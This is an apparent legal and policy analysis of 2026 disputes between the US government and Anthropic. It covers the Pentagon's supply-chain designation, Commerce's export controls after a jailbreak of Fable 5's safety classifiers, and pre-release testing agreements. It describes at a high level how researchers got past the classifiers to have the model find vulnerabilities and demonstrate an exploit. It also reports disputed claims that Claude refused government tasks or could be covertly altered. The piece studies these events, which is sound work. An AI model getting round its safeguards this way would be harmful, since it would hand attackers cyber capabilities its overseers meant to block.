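| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts it names | Sabotage, or maliciously introducing an unwanted function | The same, plus extracting data |
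| Catch-all for other acts | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the product or system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its function |
| Does it cover Anthropic's conduct? | No, according to Lin | Yes, according to Katsas and Rao |

In its final ruling of 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California read section 3252 as a law about covert attacks. Congress passed the law in 2010 because it feared counterfeit parts and malicious code. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Judge Lin saw no resemblance between such attacks and a supplier publicly stating its contract terms. She wrote that a vendor does not become an adversary whenever it asks probing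 questions or stubbornly insists on particular terms.

To meet this definition, the government had to argue that Anthropic might secretly sabotage Claude, but its explanation of how this might happen kept changing. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and that the danger was a "poisoned" future version. Lin found no articulable reason to expect sabotage from Anthropic.

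The court in Washington did not require the government to show a secret plan. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as calling this a "certainty" rather than merely a risk. He had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but he read the law as making the supplier's reasons irrelevant. He also accepted that Lin could reasonably have found no bad motive, because the words "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility, while "any person" and "manipulate" do not.

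Anthropic's openness about its limits helped it in one court, where it was evidence under section 3252 that the company was not a saboteur, but hurt it in the other, where it amounted to an admission under section 4713.

Henderson, in dissent, thought the majority had read one word out of context. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions. Courts usually read a catch-all phrase as covering more things of the same kind, so she would limit it to deceptive or subversive manipulation. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports her view that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary wrongly says Henderson argued that Anthropic did fit the definition.

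The majority's reading has some merit. Congress wrote section 4713 eight years after section 3252 and chose broader words. It also added "extract data" to the list, and a company can extract data without malice. But The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as taking "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". Every software maker does that to its own product. If manipulation in that sense is enough, it is hard to see why Congress mentioned sabotage or malice. Henderson's reading gives those words some effect.

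The two courts also described Claude differently. Lin accepted that Anthropic's limits on Pentagon work existed only as written terms. The D.C. Circuit majority said that built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that Anthropic later resolved those cases. One well-documented case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model rather than Claude Gov. The analysis also notes that the government had abandoned its claim about control after deployment, and that the majority was satisfied because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

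The majority still had a reasonable worry. The Pentagon tests each version of Claude, but no test covers every situation a weapons system will meet, and a refusal learned in training might first appear in a situation the tests missed. But the same is true of the models the Pentagon bought instead.

### Could the Pentagon have done less, and should it have given warning?

Hegseth had stated in writing, as both statutes require, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Lin found no reasoning behind the statement. Section 3252 also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which less intrusive measures it considered and why it rejected them. Hegseth sent identical letters to six committees, and they discussed no such measures. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with the company.

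The obvious milder measure was to stop buying Claude. The Pentagon replied that this would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not raised the point in his memorandum, and that ordinary rules already bar contractors from giving most subcontracts above $45,000 to a debarred company. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, and the ordinary version of Claude may well be one, so the Pentagon had a better argument than its paperwork shows.

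The D.C. Circuit majority accepted Hegseth's finding and, according to the National Law Review, his choice of a "clean break" over a slow and uncertain system-by-system review of Claude's uses. Anthropic complained that the designation had branded it a threat to national security. The majority answered that a contract termination citing the same concerns would have been just as damaging, and noted that the company's reported value had since risen above $900 billion. The comparison with a contract termination is unconvincing, because an agency can end a contract for its own convenience without accusing the supplier of anything.

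The courts split again over due process, the Fifth Amendment rule that the government must normally hear a person before taking away a legal right. Lin held that the government had taken away Anthropic's right to compete for federal work and damaged its reputation, which together entitled the company to notice and a chance to reply beforehand. She saw no emergency that could excuse denying it either one. A hearing might also have made a difference, because the memorandum relied on a mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and the company could easily have corrected that mistake.

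The majority in Washington thought a chance to object afterwards was enough, because the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly and had promptly told Anthropic its reasons. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority also treated procedural failings as harmless, reasoning that an earlier hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That is hard to reconcile with a ruling the D.C. Circuit itself had issued on 18 August in a case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court said in that case that it "cannot presume" a chance to respond would have made no difference, and Lin quoted the phrase against the government nine days later. The claim of urgency also fits poorly with a six-month phase-out, although the Pentagon could say that it urgently needed to start.

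### Was it retaliation or a failed negotiation?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for what it says about public issues. Judge Lin ruled that the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic, but the D.C. Circuit majority found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion.

Lin applied a two-stage legal test. Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's measures and that they were harsh enough to deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government could then defeat the claim only by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech, not merely that it could have.

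For the first stage, Lin relied mainly on what officials had written. Hegseth accused Anthropic in a post of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael listed the company's conduct in the press among the factors that raised its risk level in his memorandum. The timing supported the same conclusion. The government had recorded no concerns for two years, then publicly punished Anthropic the day after Amodei's refusal, before anyone had written the risk assessment.

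On the second stage, the government said that a silent refusal would have led to the same result. Lin did not believe it, partly because government lawyers had told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. From this she concluded that signing the contract would not have saved the company. That inference is weaker than the rest of her reasoning, because what the lawyers argued in the summer is poor evidence of what Hegseth intended in the winter. His ultimatum had offered Anthropic a way out, and nothing suggests that he would have gone ahead with the exclusion if the company had agreed.

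The majority in Washington took the view that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, and would have done so whatever the company had said in public. According to the National Law Review, the majority observed that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal, and that the Pentagon had kept seeking a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

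Both courts knew that the talks had continued, but they drew opposite conclusions. The majority reasoned that an official who wants to silence a company would not keep trying to sign a contract with it. Lin thought two efforts had run in parallel, a private negotiation that was going fairly well and a public punishment meant as an example to others. She thought it plausible that the Pentagon would have quietly made a deal once the punishment was over.

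The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different measures. Lin was reviewing a ban across the whole government and an order that defence contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. A failed negotiation doesn't explain those measures well, because neither was needed to get Claude out of military systems. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only an exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, which is much closer to what an angry customer might do anyway. Courts also give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer than when it regulates. Lin held that the ban and the order went well beyond a customer's decisions, and that Anthropic would have won even under the looser test for the government as a customer.

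Even so, the findings cannot both be right, because Hegseth signed the two designations on the same day after the same quarrel. The Pentagon probably had mixed motives. Anthropic's refusal set off the exclusion, as the ultimatum shows, and its public criticism helps to explain why the Pentagon chose such an extreme measure. When motives are mixed, the result depends on how much proof a court demands from the government, and Lin demanded far more than Katsas and Rao did.

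### Which restrictions are still in force

| Restriction | What the courts did | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The president's order that every agency stop using Anthropic's technology | Lin ruled it unlawful and barred agencies from carrying it out | Blocked |
| Hegseth's ban on any commercial activity between military contractors and Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful, after the government conceded that no statute supported it | Blocked |
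| The section 3252 designation, covering national security systems | Lin set it aside | Not in force |
| The section 4713 designation, covering Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it in April and upheld it in September | In force |

Lin's ruling still allows an agency to drop Claude for a lawful reason, such as price or performance. She ruled in favour of four bodies that had taken no part in the exclusion, including the Social Security Administration and the Federal Reserve Board. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no power to issue his order, but blocked the order because its purpose was retaliatory and there had been no hearing. She refused to delay her decision by even a week. The government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of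 War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

The California victory changes little for defence work, because the surviving designation applies to the same work as the other one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted that the government only had to win once. The ruling matters much more to civilian agencies and to contractors' private business. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when its supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a fair reason to choose another supplier, and Lin's ruling lets the Pentagon do so.

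Which uses are forbidden is less clear than the table suggests. The section 4713 ban applies to contractors through clauses in their contracts, and the standard clause covers use "as part of the performance of the contract". A law firm writing in the National Law Review asks whether that includes company-wide accounting software that runs on Claude, or a tool that the same employees use for both military and civilian projects. The firm thinks some contractors may remove Claude altogether, which would bring back part of the wider ban that Lin struck down.

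### How far does the majority's reading reach?

The National Law Review also warns that the D.C. Circuit's decision could turn ordinary commercial features into grounds for a designation. A company that can push software updates could "manipulate" its product, and a cloud provider that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access. Both examples come from the law firm, and the court did not rule on either.

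Both examples seem to fit the definition as the majority reads it. But a designation also requires a finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure would be enough. In the unpaid-bill case, the milder measure is to pay the bill, and even a deferential court would be unlikely to overlook that. The updates example is more worrying. The natural safeguard is to test each update before installing it, but the majority upheld the exclusion even though the Pentagon already did that with Claude.

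A later court could still limit the decision to its facts. Besides Anthropic's training, the majority cited tasks that Claude had refused and a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. A supplier that sends out routine updates and has no disputes gives an agency neither that kind of evidence nor a reason to act.

The main danger is to suppliers that have a dispute with the government. Almost any modern software company now meets the definition, so an agency that wants to punish one over a contract term already has legal grounds. Henderson made this point in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, saying that the contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being designated a national security threat. OpenAI, for example, meets the definition because it has more "control" over the models it supplies to the Pentagon than Anthropic ever had over Claude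 Gov. Its good relationship with the Pentagon protects it, but that could change.

Challenges under section 4713 go to the D.C. Circuit, so any correction of the reading would probably have to come from that court's full bench, the Supreme Court or Congress. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the three judges or the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. Anthropic also argues that the ruling conflicts with the circuit's own due process decisions, wrongly excuses the Pentagon from the statute's notice requirements, and ignores plain evidence of retaliation. A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials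 Back Anthropic*).

The government argued in its reply of 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, Foretek reported. That is hard to accept, because this is the first ruling on what section 4713 means, and the D.C. Circuit itself said in April that it could find almost no precedent to guide it. However, full appeals courts rarely rehear cases, and no decision had been reported by early December.

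## Why were two Anthropic models shut off and then restored within three weeks?

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards and could not get Anthropic to withdraw the model. It lifted the restriction 18 days later, after Anthropic had blocked the reported technique and promised to work more closely with the government on future releases. Each step took only a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and no court ruled on whether he had the power to impose the restriction.

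The Pentagon had already excluded Anthropic by then because it worried that Claude would refuse to do what military users asked. Commerce, by contrast, was concerned that users could get Fable to do things it was supposed to refuse.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive cybersecurity. It put Fable 5 on general sale. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so Fable's safeguards mattered a great deal.

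The most important of these were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look like dangerous cyber work. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks. Before the launch, the US government, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic look for jailbreaks. Nobody found a universal one, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*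 (2026) that the company had told the government about the planned release date several times and that the government did not object.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak its researchers had found. The call surprised many people because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud service. But Amazon may have been responding to a request. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a Politico source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

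Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", without saying what the threat was. Amodei then argued his case in a series of calls with officials, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to IAPP's summary of Politico's account. Amodei said the jailbreak was narrow, and Bessent told him he was making a bad decision.

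Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. According to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), it required an individual licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer" of the two models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance and set no end date for the requirement.

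The letter restricted only foreigners' access, but it took effect at once and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable. Its less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal that afternoon, so they probably did not mind that the letter had the same result.

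### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. The government's case has to be pieced together from a White House adviser's post on X, anonymous briefings and later testimony to Congress.

The adviser was David Sacks, who had been the administration's AI "czar" and now co-chaired the president's council on science and technology. He said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, and the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. By Sacks's account, Amodei said the jailbreak was not serious and refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the controls. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, which it had always said must come first. He also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Albergotti (2026) in *White House's export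 limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*.

Other officials complained about the company's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the request seriously enough and had damaged the government's trust. Officials had reportedly told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test of the executive order of 2 June, which invited developers to offer their most capable models for early review. The official also claimed the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

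These accounts can be reconciled, since Anthropic could have been willing to repair a flaw while refusing to withdraw a product in 90 minutes on evidence it had not seen. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access". Officials seem to have wanted the company to pause access first and argue later. That is reasonable when nobody yet knows how bad a flaw is, because losing a new model for a few days does less harm than a serious cyberattack. But it is less reasonable to expect a company to agree without details it can check.

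Another reason was the White House's suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti. How the government came to suspect this is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned it in their conversations. If the suspicion was well founded, it would be the best justification for an export control, but no official has publicly given evidence for it.

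Anthropic's main public objection was that nobody could launch a frontier model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall. The administration's answer, which an official gave to Axios, was that no other model on the market had passed the level of danger that Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government first. The standard was therefore stricter only for the strongest model. That makes more sense as a response to what a jailbreak might eventually release than to what this one had actually produced.

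In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, Commerce's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks" of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, Commerce's testing body. Lutnick's letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, so any evaluation of Amazon's particular finding must have been hurried. But government testers had worked with the model before its launch, and officials may have relied partly on what the testers learned then.

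### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Its statement on the night of the shutdown had made the finding sound milder, mentioning only that the model had identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Administration officials made a much stronger claim, telling Fox Business that the workaround had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

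Anthropic tried the researchers' tasks on other models to see whether they could match Fable's results. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. An attacker could therefore have got those results from other models on 12 June, and still could after Fable was shut off.

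Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. Over 80 people from the security industry, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, also asked Lutnick in an open letter to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

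Anthropic's comparison shows that the results in the report were ordinary, but it cannot show what a skilled attacker would have obtained by developing the same approach further against the most capable cyber model in the world. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos and got only as far as the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless. The government had good reason to doubt that on the first evening, before anyone had checked. The doubt was harder to sustain after two weeks of joint testing, and officials' public statements gave no example of the jailbreak producing anything that a weaker model could not.

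Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for Commerce, because Kessler named CAISI as the body responsible for assessing such risks. Still, safeguards can be very strong overall and have a gap that matters. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that reviewers at the National Security Agency had also raised concerns about jailbreaks, so the government's own experts may have disagreed.

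Anthropic then trained a new classifier, in close contact with the government, that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company says the answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The 99 per cent figure covers only this known technique and does not measure how well Fable will resist the next one. Anthropic has said since the launch that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

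The new classifier also wrongly flags more ordinary coding and debugging requests. When it blocks a request, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic was right about the original finding, the fix made Fable less useful to programmers to block something Opus 4.8 could already do. But it also gave the government a specific fix to cite.

### Did Commerce have the power to do this?

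Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, which Commerce can send privately, without the public notice and comment that normally come before a new rule. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that the order against Anthropic had at least a plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's designation. But both legal grounds that Lutnick cited have problems.

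One was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the letter. In the text published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the same section requires before it identifies a technology for control. Kessler later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that none was needed, because is-informed letters don't go through the process that applies to licences. That explains why the State, Defense and Energy departments did not have to sign off, but not why the notice process in section 4817 did not apply.

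The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. That section concerns items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thought that Mythos's reported abilities gave this concern some factual basis. A Chinese intelligence service could also use a front company in a friendly country, which is an argument for controls that reach beyond China. But Lutnick required a licence for every foreigner in the world and identified no military intelligence use for the models. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for such a broad requirement on these grounds.

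Commerce can rely on either ground only if using a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company exports an item by sending it abroad, and makes a "deemed export" by releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. Someone who uses Fable in Toronto receives neither the model nor any controlled technology or source code. The prompt goes to Anthropic's servers and an answer comes back, but the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, stay on those servers.

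Commerce had applied this reasoning to cloud software for years. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS told companies that letting customers use software remotely was not an export if the companies transferred no technology or source code. The industry relied on those opinions, and they were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS added in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release of it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration abandoned, would have controlled certain model weights but not the use of a model.

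According to the essay, Commerce's best argument for the change is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Enough access can then transfer some of the technology, and Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the regulations already accept a similar risk in ordinary software. Giving a foreigner a program's machine-readable object code is not a deemed export, even though engineers can, with effort, work back from it to the source code.

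Under another approach Rozenshtein has suggested, an individual answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for developing a controlled item. That would avoid the question of whether Anthropic had released the model, since the company plainly releases the model's answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole and named no controlled item that their answers would help anyone build.

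Commerce had a stronger legal case for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights probably does release the technology. Only two weeks later, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, making the part of his letter with the best legal basis one of the first he dropped.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce the missing power by adding remote access by foreigners to the activities that export law covers. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* showed it still waiting in the Senate's banking committee in late June. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce does not yet have this authority. That inference is fair but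 not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have.

A customer's lawsuit nearly led a court to decide whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for litigators, employs Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other law. It said it had lost "the latest tool at the center of its development instantaneously" and that this threatened its existence. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*.

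*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls. The judge therefore never ruled on those claims. Commerce has not given up its theory that export law covers remote use. Lutnick attributed the withdrawal of the controls to a new evaluation of the risks that the models "now presented", and did not concede that the theory was wrong.

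### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but complied with it and negotiated. Its senior technical staff flew to Washington over the first weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June.

On 26 June, Lutnick told Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that their work had "yielded significant progress". He exempted certain trusted partners, along with their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies got the model back. Fable remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 to a small group, at the government's request.

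Mythos came back before Fable even though it had fewer safeguards. The government could check who was using Mythos, but Fable was open to anyone with an account, so preventing misuse depended on Fable's safeguards. The order of return shows that officials cared at least as much about who used the models as about the technology.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide the next day. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

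Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of commitments the same day:

- **Testing before release.** Government partners will get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- **Sharing information.** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, tell the government about them and let it test the new safeguards. It will also share its threat reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse created by the June executive order.
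- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic had been doing some of this for nearly two years, and said so. The early access, dedicated staff and computing power go further than before, but the list doesn't specify a number of days or an amount of computing power, so it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had broken its commitments. That vagueness matters because the right Lutnick reserved lets the government decide that Anthropic has not cooperated enough and shut off its best models again the same day.

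Anthropic called the industry standard voluntary, and the June executive order is voluntary too. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. The day after the shutdown, a person quoted by Axios had already called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". No developer needs a licence by default, so that description goes a little too far, but it would be unwise to release a model as capable as Mythos against the government's wishes.

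Anthropic had its own reasons to settle quickly. It had filed confidentially to go public a few weeks earlier, and Bove points out that investors would worry if the government could turn off the company's models at will. Anthropic also did not object in principle to the government stopping a release. On 12 June it said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair process set out in law, and on 30 June it again asked for binding rules that apply equally to every frontier developer.

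### What the shutdown cost customers and defenders

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Even companies with only American staff lost access. Individuals could switch to another model, but businesses had more trouble because many had built Fable into their software only days before. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for companies, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a sales platform or coding tool might call the model automatically, without any employee choosing it. The firm advised clients to find every such connection, check which foreign employees could reach the model, and review their contracts and data rules before switching to a substitute.

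The loss was more serious for people who use these models to repair software. Mythos 5's first users were defenders, and the letter cut off their access because of a flaw in Fable's safeguards. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). She said it kept the model from allied governments just when they were supposed to use it for cyber defence. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the shutdown stunted allies' cyber capabilities. Some allied politicians began to describe American control over the models as a kill switch.

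Foreign defenders also waited longer than American ones. The exemption of 26 June covered a set of US organisations. By 30 June the licence requirement had ended for every country, but Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government to expand Mythos 5 to its other Glasswing partners, domestic and international.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Officials and Anthropic had argued on 12 June without any agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic proposed one on 30 June and began developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

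| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even an expert's work |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow tasks | The same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
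| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score higher on ease, since Anthropic officials told the government that the jailbreak was relatively simple. The proposal did not set out how to combine the scores, so two people could agree on all four and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

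A developer will also be tempted to give jailbreaks of its own product low ratings. Sharing the scale with competitors and the government reduces that problem, especially if an outside body such as CAISI does the scoring. Anthropic also opened a programme for researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable and said it would watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity. On 12 June, however, no one had yet confirmed the severity, and the government wanted the model offline during the investigation while Anthropic wanted to keep selling it. A rating scale can shorten such an investigation, but someone still has to decide whether the model stays available in the meantime.

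## Why did agreements to test unreleased models survive a change of administration?

The testing agreements lasted because they required little of either side, and because the Trump administration could describe the same work as national security instead of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two in August 2024, under President Biden. Both were still in effect, in revised form, in May 2026, when three more developers signed their own. The agency that does the testing has been much less stable. It has had three names, lost two directors in 2026 and published very little since that June.

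### From safety to national security

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, written statements of what two parties intend to do. They gave the US AI Safety Institute access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also research together how to measure a model's abilities and reduce its risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

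The institute grew out of the Biden order on AI safety that Trump rescinded in January 2025. No statute protected the institute, but the new administration kept it and renamed it CAISI that June. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised they would no longer limit innovators. The tasks he set for CAISI included making voluntary agreements with developers and testing for dangerous capabilities, both of which the institute was already doing.

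| | August 2024 | June 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Stated purpose | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI | Help industry harness and secure commercial AI | The same, for "SI" |
| Risks to test for | "A range of risk areas" | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | The same |
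| Work on foreign matters | Collaboration with the UK institute | Assess adversaries' AI and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation | The same |
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lutnick narrowed the range of risks CAISI examined and added a lot of work on foreign models, including tests for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave). This gave CAISI findings to publish that suited an administration intent on beating China. It released critical evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026, and Senator Budd, a Republican, praised this work in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

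The second renaming changed even less. Executive Order 14434 directed the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). NIST replaced "AI" with "SI" in the June 2025 mission statement and kept nearly every other word.

### What the agreements provide and what they lack

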